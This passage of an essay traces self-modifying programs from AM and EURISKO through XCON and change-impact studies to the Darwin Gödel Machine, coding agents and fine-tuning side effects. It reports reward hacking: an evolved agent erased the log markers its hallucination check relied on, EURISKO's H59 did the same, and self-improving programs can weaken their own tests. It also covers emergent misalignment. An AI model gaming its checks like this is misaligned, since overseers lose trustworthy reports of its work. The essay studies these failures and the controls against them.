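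Lenat was familiar with the frame problem, but he gave a different reason for the failure of his earlier program, AM (1976). AM started with 243 heuristics and concepts from set theory, and went on to define numbers and prime numbers. It represented each concept as a piece of Lisp code that tests whether something is an example. The code for "set of sets" checks that a thing is a set and that each of its elements is a set. If AM replaced "set" with "list" in both places, it got the code for a list of lists, which is also a sensible concept.

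Lenat concluded that AM had worked because Lisp is so well suited to mathematics that a small change to a short definition often gives another useful one. But AM built new concepts out of old ones, and as its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, changes to them became much less likely to give anything useful. Changes to heuristics were even less likely to work, because many heuristics had conditions or actions more than a page long. When Lenat applied AM's heuristics to each other to try to get new ones, the results were terrible "time after time".

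In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown write that AM was ultimately limited by its inability to discover powerful new heuristics for the fields it opened up. They had thought they could easily fix this by making heuristics one more subject for the program to explore, but it was much harder than they expected.

### Concepts that lead nowhere

Ken Haase of MIT rebuilt EURISKO as a program called Cyrano. In *Discovery Systems* (1986), he accepted Lenat and Brown's explanation but thought it was incomplete. A discovery program builds new concepts from those it has already formed, so its methods have to work on its own results as well as on the concepts it started with.

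One of AM's heuristics, CANONIZE, failed to meet this requirement. AM had a test for whether two lists are equal, and had made from it a looser test for whether two lists have the same length. CANONIZE looked for a way to rewrite lists so that any two of the same length would become equal. It did this by replacing every element with the symbol T, so that (dog, cat, cow) and (7, 8, 9) both become (T, T, T). Lenat named these lists of Ts "Numbers", and AM made its most significant discoveries by working on them.

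However, CANONIZE recognised only a few simple ways of altering lists, such as reordering or deleting elements, and it could do nothing with numbers. In a second paper, *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) pointed out that AM used CANONIZE only once, because its first success had made it obsolete. He contrasted it with a heuristic that defines a new concept from the overlap when some but not all examples of one concept are also examples of another. AM used this heuristic to get from factorizations to primes, and could then apply it to the primes.

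CANONIZE worked as Lenat had designed it and broke nothing. It became less useful with the move to numbers even though its text stayed the same, so one could still call the loss a side effect of that move. But predicting the loss would not have helped AM, which had no better heuristic to use instead.

### Missing knowledge and slow computers

In *The Nature of Heuristics* (1980), Lenat described acquiring knowledge as the bottleneck in building expert systems, and proposed discovery by the program itself as a long-range solution. But EURISKO needed a good deal of knowledge before it could discover anything. For the war game about fleets of spaceships, people added 146 concepts by hand, each about half a page long. In 1984 Lenat began Cyc, a project in which people entered common-sense knowledge by hand. This suggests he had come to think a program must know a lot before it can discover much,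 although a researcher's choice of a new project is weak evidence about why the old one stalled.

The missing-knowledge explanation partly overlaps with the frame-problem explanation, because a program with more programming knowledge would also better predict the effects of its edits.

Computing power was scarce too. EURISKO used 1,300 hours of computer time on the fleets and about ten times as much on microchip design, where only about one plausible candidate in 500 was interesting. Lenat estimated that testing a heuristic took about ten times as much effort as testing an ordinary concept, because the program might have to create and test a dozen concepts along the way. If the same ratio held one level up, testing a heuristic for finding heuristics would take about a hundred times as much effort as testing a concept.

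Faster computers would have helped, but perhaps not for long. Haase noted that the number of possible concepts grows explosively once a program can combine its own results. Combining 100 concepts in ordered pairs gives 10,000 possible new ones, and combining those in pairs gives 100 million. A computer a thousand times as fast would still take about ten times as long on the second round as the original took on the first. Such a program has to use heuristics to choose which small part of this space to search, so more computing power could not make up for bad heuristics indefinitely.

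Researchers did not properly test any of these explanations at the time. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure for AI, because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to understand its successes and failures. This is a little harsh, and Haase praised Lenat for doing more follow-up than was usual in the field. But Lenat admitted that his argument was circular, because he had drawn his conclusions about discovery from AM and EURISKO and then used them to explain how the two programs had behaved.

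### Three tests

The frame problem would be a specific barrier, and not just one difficulty among many, if the history of these programs gave the right answers to three questions:

1. Did runs end because of side effects that the program had not foreseen?
2. Would the rival explanations predict the same ending?
3. Did progress follow when somebody contained the side effects?

A side effect here means a change to something the edit was not meant to change. An edit can also fail to do what it was meant to do. Better prediction would help a program reject both kinds of bad edit, but the program would still need a way to come up with good ones.

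### Whether side effects ended the runs

EURISKO provides the best evidence that those programs stopped improving. Its main loop selected a task, carried it out and reviewed the results. Lenat represented this loop in the same form as EURISKO's other concepts, so that the program could improve its own control code. He reported that this "has always resulted in bugs", and blamed an inadequate mastery of programming and of models of learning, among other things.

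EURISKO also edited other parts of its code. Lisp has a fast test, EQ, for whether two expressions are the same object in memory, and a more general test, EQUAL, for whether they have the same contents. EURISKO learned that EQ could often replace EQUAL, and made that change in its own code. Lenat had chosen between the two tests fairly carefully when he wrote the program, so most of these edits introduced bugs, though a few were improvements.

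EURISKO similarly discovered that NCONC could replace APPEND. Both join two lists, but APPEND copies the first list, while NCONC is faster because it alters the first list. Any other procedure that uses that list will then get extra elements at the end, even though its code is unchanged. EURISKO did learn from such cases, by defining a class of Lisp functions that are fast but dangerous.

Still, these side effects did not end EURISKO's work. Its fleet designs kept improving, while Lenat reviewed the results about every 12 hours of machine time and removed heuristics he considered invalid or undesirable. He gave himself 60% of the credit for winning the tournament and the program 40%, and said neither could have won alone. In this respect EURISKO was like the programs in Dennett's remark, and nobody knows how it would have done if Lenat had left it alone for a month.

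EURISKO's progress in mathematics was limited for other reasons. After about 500 hours, it had considered a thousand new concepts and found 200 interesting, including 11 valuable new heuristics. But none of its heuristics was both powerful and specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat suggested that mathematicians had already explored these fields too thoroughly, or that he had organised the program's mathematical knowledge too rigidly, and did not mention side effects.

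The other programs are weaker evidence for a specific barrier. HACKER detected the damage in the three-block problem but had trouble finding a better plan. 3-Lisp was a programming language that wasn't meant to improve itself, so there was no series of improvements for side effects to stop. PRODIGY and Soar are stronger evidence than these two, because neither predicted which new rules would slow it down, but PRODIGY could measure the slowdown and reverse it.

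### Whether the rivals predict the same ending

The fact that a program improved more slowly as it grew doesn't favour any of these explanations over the others, because they all predict it. It should happen if new rules upset old ones. Lenat's account predicts it because longer definitions make useful changes rarer, and Haase's because the program will eventually form concepts that its methods can't use. If computing power is the limit, each round of combinations takes longer to search than the last.

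In one bad edit, EURISKO made a more general version of a successful heuristic, H12, by changing AND to OR in the quick test of whether it might be relevant. The new version passed the quick test much more often, but it was truly relevant no more often than H12, and the test was no faster. EURISKO eliminated the new version and created several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake, including one against replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions. The edit failed to improve the heuristic but damaged nothing else, which is what Lenat's explanation predicts.

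The switch from APPEND to NCONC, by contrast, achieves its purpose but causes harm elsewhere in the program. Lenat reported that early attempts to modify heuristics almost always produced useless rules, "often worse than useless", but he did not count how many failed in each way. His examples suggest that the rival explanations account for most of EURISKO's trouble with heuristics, and side effects for a larger share of its trouble with Lisp code.

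This division matters because Haase also expected a discovery program's search to become less effective as its stock of concepts grew, so that the program would eventually have to examine and modify its own search methods to keep going. Lenat tried something very similar when he had EURISKO modify its control code, and the attempts always ended in bugs. If both men were right, programs like AM first slow down because they lack suitable heuristics and concepts, then run into side effects when they try to repair the methods that should supply them. The frame problem would then be part of the explanation only at the second stage.

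HACKER and PRODIGY both relied on material that people had supplied, so they could be expected to level off even if none of their edits had side effects. The same goes for Soar, because it made chunks but did not rewrite the method that made them. 3-Lisp had no component that looked for improvements, so the frame problem is not needed to explain why it found none.

### Whether containing side effects helped

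Lenat solved the problem of long heuristics in EURISKO by splitting their code into slots. For instance, he noticed that many heuristics printed something as their last action, so he created a separate slot for final printing and moved those commands there. As he and EURISKO added slots, the average piece of code in each one shrank from 60 lines to 3, and EURISKO began to produce valuable heuristics.

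Progress seems to have depended on how well the effects of each edit were contained. Suppose an edit to one line has a 95% chance of being compatible with each other line in the same piece of code, and works only if it is compatible with all of them. The edit would work about 90% of the time (0.95²) in a 3-line piece, but only about 5% of the time (0.95⁵⁹) in a 60-line piece. Lenat similarly described large programs as thousands of pieces in "a kind of unstable equilibrium".

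But the slots also identified what each piece of code was for. Every entry in the slot for defining new concepts had the same format and purpose, and took about the same time to run. This made sensible edits easier to generate, so the improvement supports Lenat's explanation at least as much as the one from side effects. To distinguish the two explanations, somebody would have had to divide the code into equally short pieces without giving the pieces any particular purpose.

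Containment also lasted only as long as somebody kept renewing it. EURISKO needed about one new kind of slot for every seven heuristics it found, and Lenat expected it to get stuck if the set of slots stopped growing. His protected code stopped heuristics from interfering with the scoring, but he doesn't report that EURISKO could then improve its own control code.

The remedies for slow rules in PRODIGY and expensive chunks in Soar show that side effects had been holding these programs back. If side effects had been the main obstacle to bootstrapping, both programs should then have gone on to improve their own way of learning, but neither did. Tate's planner INTERPLAN overcame HACKER's limit on reordering goals through a better search for plans rather than better protection. 3-Lisp had no side effects to contain, because nobody had given it any improvements to make.

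### XCON and the people who changed it

A program that people maintain can help separate the effects of self-reference from those of *coupling*, the degree to which one part depends on others. XCON was an expert system that the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used to configure computer systems. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reported that it had grown to 6,200 rules over seven years, and that about half of them changed every year. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was getting harder to change, so DEC developed a new rule language called RIME and began writing a successor in it.

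Rules in such a system typically affect each other through a shared store of facts, as CREDIT affects PICK through the score table. With 6,200 rules, about 19 million pairs could interact this way, though presumably most don't.

Other expert systems besides XCON had maintenance problems. Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal (1987), in *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support*, treat coupling between rules as a maintenance problem and offer a way to measure it. Yen, Juang and MacGregor, in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, emphasise instead that developers usually haven't properly specified what each rule is supposed to do. This makes the rules hard to understand and therefore to modify, even apart from how they interact.

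Self-reference can't explain why XCON became hard to change, because people made the changes. Unclear and interacting rules are enough to explain it, and EURISKO's edits to its Lisp code could easily have failed for the same reasons. Yet XCON's maintainers kept changing thousands of rules a year and the system kept working, which is evidence that interacting rules alone don't necessarily stop change.

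But the yearly rate counts changes, not improvements. Many changes may only have kept XCON up to date with DEC's products. The maintainers also knew a great deal about computers and could judge which consequences of an edit were worth checking. So XCON's survival is compatible with the view that a program without this ability would have failed, whether we call the ability a solution to the relevance problem or just knowledge.

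Self-reference makes recovery harder. A bad rule in XCON might give a customer the wrong cable, but it didn't affect the maintainers' ability to fix rules. When EURISKO introduced a bug into its control code, it damaged the code it needed to find the bug, so Lenat had to fix the bug himself.

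## Making the change first and testing it afterwards

XCON's maintainers changed thousands of rules a year, and they almost certainly didn't foresee every effect of those changes. Programmers are generally rather bad at predicting what their changes will do, so they run the program afterwards to find out. Most programs that edit their own code now also test their changes by running the modified code.

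### How well programmers predict a change

*How Well Do Experienced Software Developers Predict Software Change* (Lindvall and Sandahl, 1998) reports a four-year study of a software project at the Swedish telecommunications company Ericsson. Before each of two releases, the developers predicted which parts of the program they would have to change to meet each new requirement. This was part of their normal work, because the company used the predictions to estimate costs and choose between requirements. Lindvall and Sandahl then compared the predictions with the edits the developers made.

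Jönsson and Lindvall, in *Impact Analysis*, give the main figures. The program had 136 classes, which are units of code in the language C++.

| | Changed | Did not change |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted to change | 30 | 0 |
| Not predicted to change | 64 | 42 |

Every class on the developers' list did change, so their precision was 100%. But the list had only 30 of the 94 classes that changed, a recall of 32%. Overall, they were right about 72 of the 136 classes, or 53%. Predicting that every class would change would have been right for 69% of them, but useless for planning. The developers' Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.22. For some requirements, they changed up to seven times as many classes as they had predicted.

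The developers didn't know they were missing so much. In a companion paper, *Traceability aspects of impact analysis in object-oriented systems* (1998), Lindvall and Sandahl report that the developers said they were sure how many classes they would have to change, but less sure how many hours the work would take. This overconfidence undermines the rule of checking a consequence when p × L > c, because someone who sets p too low will skip the check.

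The developers made their predictions before they had designed the new release, and they did not have to carry out the changes exactly as proposed. Some of the 64 missed classes may therefore reflect later decisions rather than overlooked dependencies. The developers also predicted only their own edits, not changes in the program's behaviour.

*Impact analysis in software evolution* (Lindvall, 2003) described methods that would help others repeat the study elsewhere, but no direct replication seems to have followed. The nearest later study is *A comparison of programmers' opinions in change impact analysis* (Tóth, 2010). Tóth asked 11 programmers, most of them students, what hypothetical changes to seven procedures in a small Java program would affect. Nobody made the changes, so she could compare the programmers' answers with each other and with the output of several algorithms, but not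 with the changes' actual effects. The 32% figure therefore comes from a single project in the 1990s, which is too little evidence to treat it as a constant of human ability.

For *Do Programmers do Change Impact Analysis?*, Jiang, McMillan and Santelices filmed nine professional programmers who spent two hours repairing two bugs, and surveyed 35 others. The programmers followed links through the code before making a change, and ran the program after making it. None of them used the tools that researchers have built for predicting the effects of a change.

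### Regression tests and rollback

A *regression test* checks, after a change, that something that worked before still works. The programmer stores an input together with the output it should produce, and the test fails if the program later produces something else. Even tiny edits need such checks. Jönsson and Lindvall mention that, as of 1983, some of the world's most expensive programming errors had each come from changing a single digit in a correct program.

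A large program may have thousands of tests, and running them all after every edit is slow. *Test selection* picks the tests whose results the edit could alter. A simple method is to record which procedures each test runs and, after an edit, repeat only the tests that ran an edited procedure. The tool Chianti used this kind of selection to skip about half the tests for the program Daikon. The method can miss tests if the record is incomplete. For example, after an edit to CREDIT, it would skip a test that never runs CREDIT but reads scores that CREDIT stored earlier.

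If a test fails, the usual response is *rollback*, which means restoring the version from before the edit.

Suppose the scheduler's owner has written four tests, and EDIT proposes to give 10 points per entry instead of 10 per run.

| Test | Result with old CREDIT | Result with new CREDIT |
|---|---|---|
| Points that CREDIT adds for a run with one entry | 10 | 10 |
| Points that CREDIT adds for a run with five entries | 10 | 50 |
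| PICK's choice when A has 60 points and B has 55 | A | A |
| Heuristic that runs in cycle 2 of the whole program | A | B |

The test with one entry passes under both rules, so an owner who had only this test of CREDIT would see no difference. The test of PICK also passes, because PICK still takes the higher score. The test with five entries fails because the result is now 50 instead of 10. The edit was supposed to change that number, so a programmer would probably change the expected value to 50 and carry on.

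Only the last test shows that the edit changes what PICK runs. A major advantage of testing is that the owner can write this test without foreseeing the chain from CREDIT to PICK, but the owner still has to think of testing which heuristic runs. The test's failure also doesn't show that running B is worse. That would take a test that counts useful entries.

Rollback can also fail to undo the harm. Suppose EDIT installs the new CREDIT in the running program, detects the problem after one cycle and restores the old text. The scores are still 60 for A and 95 for B. Only the leader runs, so B keeps running under the old rule too. After ten cycles the owner has 1 useful entry and 50 trivial ones, the same as if EDIT had left the new rule in place. To undo the edit, EDIT has to restore the scores as well as the text. A safer method is to try the edit on a copy of the whole program.

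### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A coding agent consists of a language model and ordinary code that lets the model read files, edit them and run commands. Because this code is itself a program, a coding agent can edit it.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a system that repeatedly changes itself and then tests the result. They kept the aim of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but replaced its proofs with tests, because they considered it impossible in practice to prove that most changes help. For example, an extra tool could confuse a model trained with different tools, even if it seems certain to help the agent.

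The system starts with one simple agent, which has a tool for running commands and a tool for viewing and editing whole files. The agent uses Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the model's weights stay fixed throughout. The system then produces 80 new agents, one at a time or a few in parallel, by repeating these steps:

1. It chooses a parent from an archive of agents.
2. The parent examines the logs of its own attempts at a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, and proposes a feature to add.
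3. The parent writes this feature into its own code, which produces a new agent. The old version stays in the archive.
4. The new agent attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the best agents go on to a total of 200.
5. The system adds the new agent to the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise the system discards it.

An agent can therefore join the archive with a lower score than its parent. Its chance of becoming a parent rises with its score and falls with the number of working children it already has. In a simplified version, the chance would be proportional to the score divided by one more than the number of children. An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has four children would get a weight of 10, and one that solves 30% and has none would get 30. The system would be three times as likely to choose the weaker agent, because it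 has not yet explored what that agent can lead to.

Zhang and colleagues used two benchmarks. In SWE-bench, an agent has to fix real problems in Python projects, and Polyglot covers several programming languages. Over the 80 rounds, the best score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on a subset of SWE-bench, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark. Among other changes, the agents began to view selected lines instead of whole files, replace a single piece of text, and make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best.

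### Why broken versions did not stop it

The Darwin Gödel Machine has no component that predicts the side effects of an edit. Some of its edits destroyed an agent's ability to edit code, and the system threw those agents away. An agent in the archive is unharmed when one of its descendants breaks, whereas Lenat had to fix EURISKO when it put a bug in its own control code.

The archive helped with less severe damage too. Zhang and colleagues ran a version of the system that kept only the latest working agent. A bad edit then made later improvements harder, and the system did worse on both benchmarks. In the full SWE-bench run, the best agent's lineage included two edits that lowered the score, both of which would have been rejected by a system that accepted only immediate improvements.

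In another comparison, which bears on reflective bootstrapping, Zhang and colleagues had the original agent make all the edits. The edited agents got better at the benchmark but never did the editing themselves. Scores rose at first, then levelled off well below those of the full system. This is decent evidence that the full system's improved agents were also better at improving agents, which none of the symbolic programs had managed for long. It isn't evidence of improvement without limit, since the run ended after 80 rounds and the model's weights stayed the same.

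The gains also carried over to a model and benchmarks that the system had not trained with. When Zhang and colleagues ran the best agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% for the original agent with the same model. The agent that had evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score. The agent that had evolved on Polyglot improved much less on SWE-bench, from 20.0% to 24.5%.

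This method is slow and expensive. A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, or roughly four hours per new agent, and Zhang and colleagues describe the fees for using the model as significant.

### A change that satisfied the measure

The system also depends on how it scores agents. Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent with a higher coding score is better at editing itself, because self-editing is a coding task. This assumption is plausible, but it covers only one of the things people might want from the agent.

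In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to use the system to reduce a kind of hallucination in which an agent claims to have used a tool when it hasn't. Their check looked for markers that the agent's code wrote into a log when the agent used a tool. One of the new agents got a perfect score without reducing the hallucination, by removing the markers, which left the check with nothing to detect.

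EURISKO's heuristic H59 had done much the same. In both cases the program left the scoring rule alone and changed the records the rule relied on.

The Darwin Gödel Machine has a protected core, as EURISKO did. The agents can't change how the system maintains the archive or chooses parents.

### Successors

Several systems from 2025 and 2026 use variations of the same loop. Their scores come from different models and subsets of tasks, so the scores don't show which method is best.

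| System | Reported result | How it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) | 17% to 53% on a subset of SWE-bench | edits its own full codebase, without the Darwin Gödel Machine's open-ended search |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% on 60 SWE-bench tasks | judges an agent by its descendants |
| A system by Liu and colleagues | 78.3% on 60 SWE-bench tasks | uses a newer, openly available model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |

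These figures come from *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026). *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that an agent found by the Huxley-Gödel Machine scored 57.0% on another version of SWE-bench when it used GPT-5, matching the best hand-designed agents.

An agent that codes well may not be good at editing itself, so it might score well and still produce poor descendants. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine instead estimates the quality of an agent's *clade*, a biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. This measure is closer to what reflective bootstrapping requires. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* also reports a theorem that, under certain assumptions, a program with the true values of this measure could simulate a Gödel machine. But the true value depends on descendants that don't exist yet, so any real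 system has to estimate it from the few it has tried.

Other successors changed how agents decide what to edit. In earlier systems, an agent usually based an edit on its own failure at one task. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) has an agent compare several agents' attempts at the same task, which makes it easier to see which difference between them affected the result. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Gödel Agent and Hyperagents let the program edit the procedure that makes its modifications. This removes part of the protected core, so the program can improve more of the improvement process but can also break more of it.

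Some designers have tightened the controls on which changes a system may keep. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* mentions a system called AIDE², which accepts a rewrite of itself only after an evaluation that is hidden from it, so it can't easily tune itself to the tests. The paper itself is about scoring edits before running them, which again relies on prediction. When each test takes hours, even a rough guess about which edits will fail can save a lot of time.

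### What coding agents break

The Darwin Gödel Machine discards its failures, but coding agents also edit programs that people use. Four studies from 2026 measure how often these agents break something that already worked or how often someone has to undo their changes.

*TensorBench* (2026) measures the share of an agent's edits that cause at least one existing test to fail. The rate was 16.1% for the newest Claude model it covers and 27.1% for that model's predecessor. For three successive versions of OpenAI's Codex, the rates were 28.1%, 36.7% and 23.6%. The second Codex version was better than the first at the assigned tasks, which shows that a model can improve at making requested changes while breaking existing tests more often. Both companies have since released stronger models.

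Rankings of coding agents tend not to show how often an edit breaks something that worked before. *TDAD* (2026) points out that SWE-bench tests for this, but its leaderboards don't report those results separately.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) follows agents over a longer period. Ten models each received chains of 20 requests to change the same program, and started a new conversation for each request. For nine of the ten, the most common new kind of failure was breaking something that already worked. This accounted for 28% of all failures, but the figure is rough because language models assigned the causes. The agents had usually broken behaviour they had added earlier in the chain. One agent decided there was "no earlier decorator contract to preserve" and redesigned some of its own work from request 8. Two tests from that request then failed.

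These mistakes look like failures to solve the relevance problem. The agent's earlier work was still in the program and would have taken little effort to read, but the agent either didn't look at it or didn't recognise that it mattered. The agent had also never seen the tests that would have revealed the mistakes.

Evidence from a working company is more reassuring, at least on the surface. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) studied an employer with a "2x" mandate for AI-assisted development. The share of *pull requests* (proposed changes to a shared program) that developers merged stayed about the same. Per developer, reverts, which undo an earlier change, rose to 1.4 times their previous level, while all pull requests rose to 1.8 times. Reverts therefore fell by about a fifth as a share of the total.

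However, the share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. He et al. warn that a steady merge rate is weak evidence of quality if review has become more lenient or more automated. Reverts are also weak evidence, because somebody has to notice the harm before undoing the change. The figures are compatible with AI-written changes being as safe as the old ones, but also with damage that nobody has found yet.

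### How much of AI development AI systems do

Coding agents now write part of the software that AI developers use to build the next agents. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. By the end of the period it covers, 17% of all pull requests contained signs of AI-written code. The true share is probably higher, since AI-written code doesn't always leave a trace. Human review became less common as signs of automation increased.

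The laboratories' own figures are much higher. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In September 2026 it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the 26% figure. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by its own measure, it had reached an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. Help Net Security (September 2026) reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

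AI systems now do a large part of the editing in at least one company, but people still help decide what to keep. They review the results much as Lenat reviewed EURISKO's every 12 hours, though they have far more to review.

### What testing can and cannot replace

A benchmark avoids much of the relevance problem because it combines many consequences into one score. If an edit to an agent's search tool damages its file editor, the agent will solve fewer tasks, even if nobody suspected a connection. A program can also use tests to answer questions about performance that it couldn't settle by proof without axioms about the world.

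But someone still has to decide what to measure. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) describes a coding agent with more than 300 tests. Several releases passed all their checks but did tasks worse or less efficiently than earlier releases, because the tests checked that the software worked correctly, not how well the agent solved problems. The Darwin Gödel Machine measures how well agents solve problems, so it would have caught a large drop of this kind, but it could have missed an edit that made an agent's code insecure.

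Rare failures are also hard to catch by testing. Suppose an edit causes a disaster in 1 run out of 1,000. A benchmark of 200 tasks will miss it 82% of the time, because 0.999²⁰⁰ is about 0.82. A 95% chance of seeing the disaster at least once requires about 3,000 runs. Even then, if a coding agent already fails half its tasks, the disaster is easy to mistake for an ordinary failure. If the rare failure is severe enough, the edit could be harmful on average even though it raises the agent's benchmark score.

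Testing is also harder when a program can write or change its own tests. *ExecCritic* (2026) trains a model to write a regression test for a bug before another model repairs it. The system keeps a test only if the unrepaired program fails it. But the program can fail a test whose expectation is wrong or unrelated to the bug, so during training the system also runs the test on a correct repair supplied by people. A program that is improving itself has no correct future version to check its tests against. If it can also edit its existing tests, weakening them is often the easiest way to pass. Hiding the tests or putting them in a protected core prevents this.

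Finally, some effects can't be undone. The scheduler can restore its old text and old scores, but it can't take back 50 trivial entries that the owner has already sent to a customer. Zhang and colleagues reduced this risk by running their agents in isolated environments with time limits and limited network access, and by not using them for real development work. But a test in an isolated copy leaves out how the real surroundings would respond. A copy of the scheduler could run for ten cycles and count the useful entries, but the test wouldn't show how the customer would react to them.

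## Side effects of changing a trained model's weights

The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote the code around a language model but did not change the model's weights. Developers often change weights by *fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Some models now write these examples themselves, which makes fine-tuning another form of self-modification.

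### Why nothing is left untouched

When EDIT replaces CREDIT, the text of STORE stays the same, and so does anything that somebody has proved from STORE's text alone. A neural network has no equivalent of STORE. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights, and it uses the same table for a question about chess as for one about French grammar. (Some models send different words through different tables, but each table still serves a great many topics.)

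Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, describe a common picture of how a layer stores facts. The subject of a question produces a list of numbers called a key, and the layer turns the key into a value that shapes the answer. Suppose we want to change one fact. Let W be the table of weights, k₁ the fact's key, and d the change we want in its value. The smallest change to W that achieves this is:

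ΔW = d k₁ᵀ / (k₁ · k₁)

The new table also changes the value for any other key, k₂, by this amount:

ΔW k₂ = d × (k₁ · k₂) / (k₁ · k₁)

The product k₁ · k₂ measures how much the two keys overlap. If k₁ is (1, 0) and k₂ is (0.6, 0.8), the second fact gets 60% of the change we intended for the first. It gets none only if the keys are perpendicular. A layer with 4,096 inputs can have at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular keys, and a large model has learned far more facts than that.

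If a network's keys were orthogonal, changing the value stored under one key would leave the values retrieved with the others unchanged. The separating conjunction (∗) provides a similar guarantee in separation logic. Without orthogonal keys, inspecting the weights reveals little about an edit's side effects. A computer can list every weight that changed and by how much, but the list doesn't show which answers will be different.

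### Editing a single fact

Some side effects of an edit are desirable. Suppose we edit a model so that it names Beth instead of Ann as Tom's mother. The model should then also name Beth's mother as Tom's grandmother, and Tom as one of Beth's children. Its answer about where Tom was born should stay the same.

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests whether an edit fails to change related facts that should change, or changes facts that should stay the same. The editing methods of the time often changed the target fact but not the facts that follow from it. According to the survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), the benchmark has about 5,000 edits, and methods that alter weights scored below 50%. Putting the new fact in the model's prompt worked better. This leaves the weights unchanged, and the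 model works out the consequences only when asked about them.

The problem persists in newer models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports results for 100 edits from the same benchmark. On facts about the edited subject that should not have changed, such as Tom's birthplace, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 were right 41% to 65% of the time. Diffusion models, which fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right, were right 51% to 73% of the time. These ranges aren't safe to compare, because each score covers only the edits that succeeded, and that number varied from 18 to 99.

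*Unlearning* tries to remove a whole topic from a model, such as one that would help somebody make a biological weapon. Removing virology, for example, may also make a model worse at questions about allergies. *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) tested eight unlearning methods with about 353,000 questions at different distances from the removed topics. With all eight methods, accuracy fell most on questions close to the removed topic and less on more distant ones. The pattern was almost the same in four models, which suggests that it depends more on the method than on the model.

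So distance in meaning is a decent guide to the average damage, but it can miss individual cases. Baser and colleagues give an example in which an edit to a political fact changes the model's answer to an unrelated question about music. This can happen because, according to the formula, the damage depends on whether the two keys overlap inside the model, and keys for unrelated topics may overlap.

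### Forgetting

A model that is updated many times may lose what it learned earlier. For *Forget About It* (2025), researchers fine-tuned models of 3 and 11 billion weights on a sequence of language tasks and kept measuring performance on the first. After 2,000 further steps, the error on the first task was of the same order of magnitude as that of a model trained on all the tasks except the first.

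A model can lose a behaviour but keep the ability behind it. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes small models that learned an artificial grammar, then trained on text with some of the grammar's rules removed. The models quickly stopped using those rules in their own output, but their ability to follow the rules when a prompt contained them lasted much longer. Testing output alone would therefore have overstated how much the models had lost.

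The usual remedy for forgetting is *replay*, which mixes some of the old training data with the new. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that replay greatly reduces forgetting, but not below a minimum set by the model's limited capacity.

Forgetting is a particular problem for models that update themselves. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system in which a model reads a passage and writes a *self-edit*, such as a list of the passage's implications. SEAL fine-tunes the model on this text, then asks it questions about the passage without showing it again. If the answers have improved, SEAL trains the model to write more self-edits like that one. This raised accuracy on the questions from 33.5% to 47.0%. In another experiment, a small model chose its own training settings for visual puzzles. After training, 72.5% of its self-edits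 led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before. Zweiger and colleagues used only eight puzzles in this test, and chose them because the model could solve them with the right settings.

The reward in SEAL depends only on the new task, so a self-edit that damages older knowledge can still receive the full reward. *STABLE* (2025) identifies this as a key limitation, because successive self-edits can overwrite what the model learned before. It adds a gate that checks each edit for forgetting, much like a regression test, and rejects the edit or scales it down if the model forgets too much.

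Evidence about SEAL's self-edits can also go out of date, because whether a self-edit helps depends on the model's weights at the time. Zweiger and colleagues dealt with this by always testing new self-edits on the current model. They also note that the model can't take its own weights into account when it writes a self-edit, because there are too many to put in its prompt. It therefore has less access to itself than a 3-Lisp program did.

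### Narrow training that changes conduct broadly

Some surprising side effects change how a model behaves in general. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly on subjects unrelated to code, an effect researchers call *emergent misalignment* (recounted in Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026, *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*). Betley and colleagues also found that training on outdated bird names can make a model answer as if it were the nineteenth century.

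Commercial training can have such effects too. Ye and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that training Claude Opus 4.7 on a set of business-skills data made the model more dishonest. Anthropic discovered this only after deploying the model.

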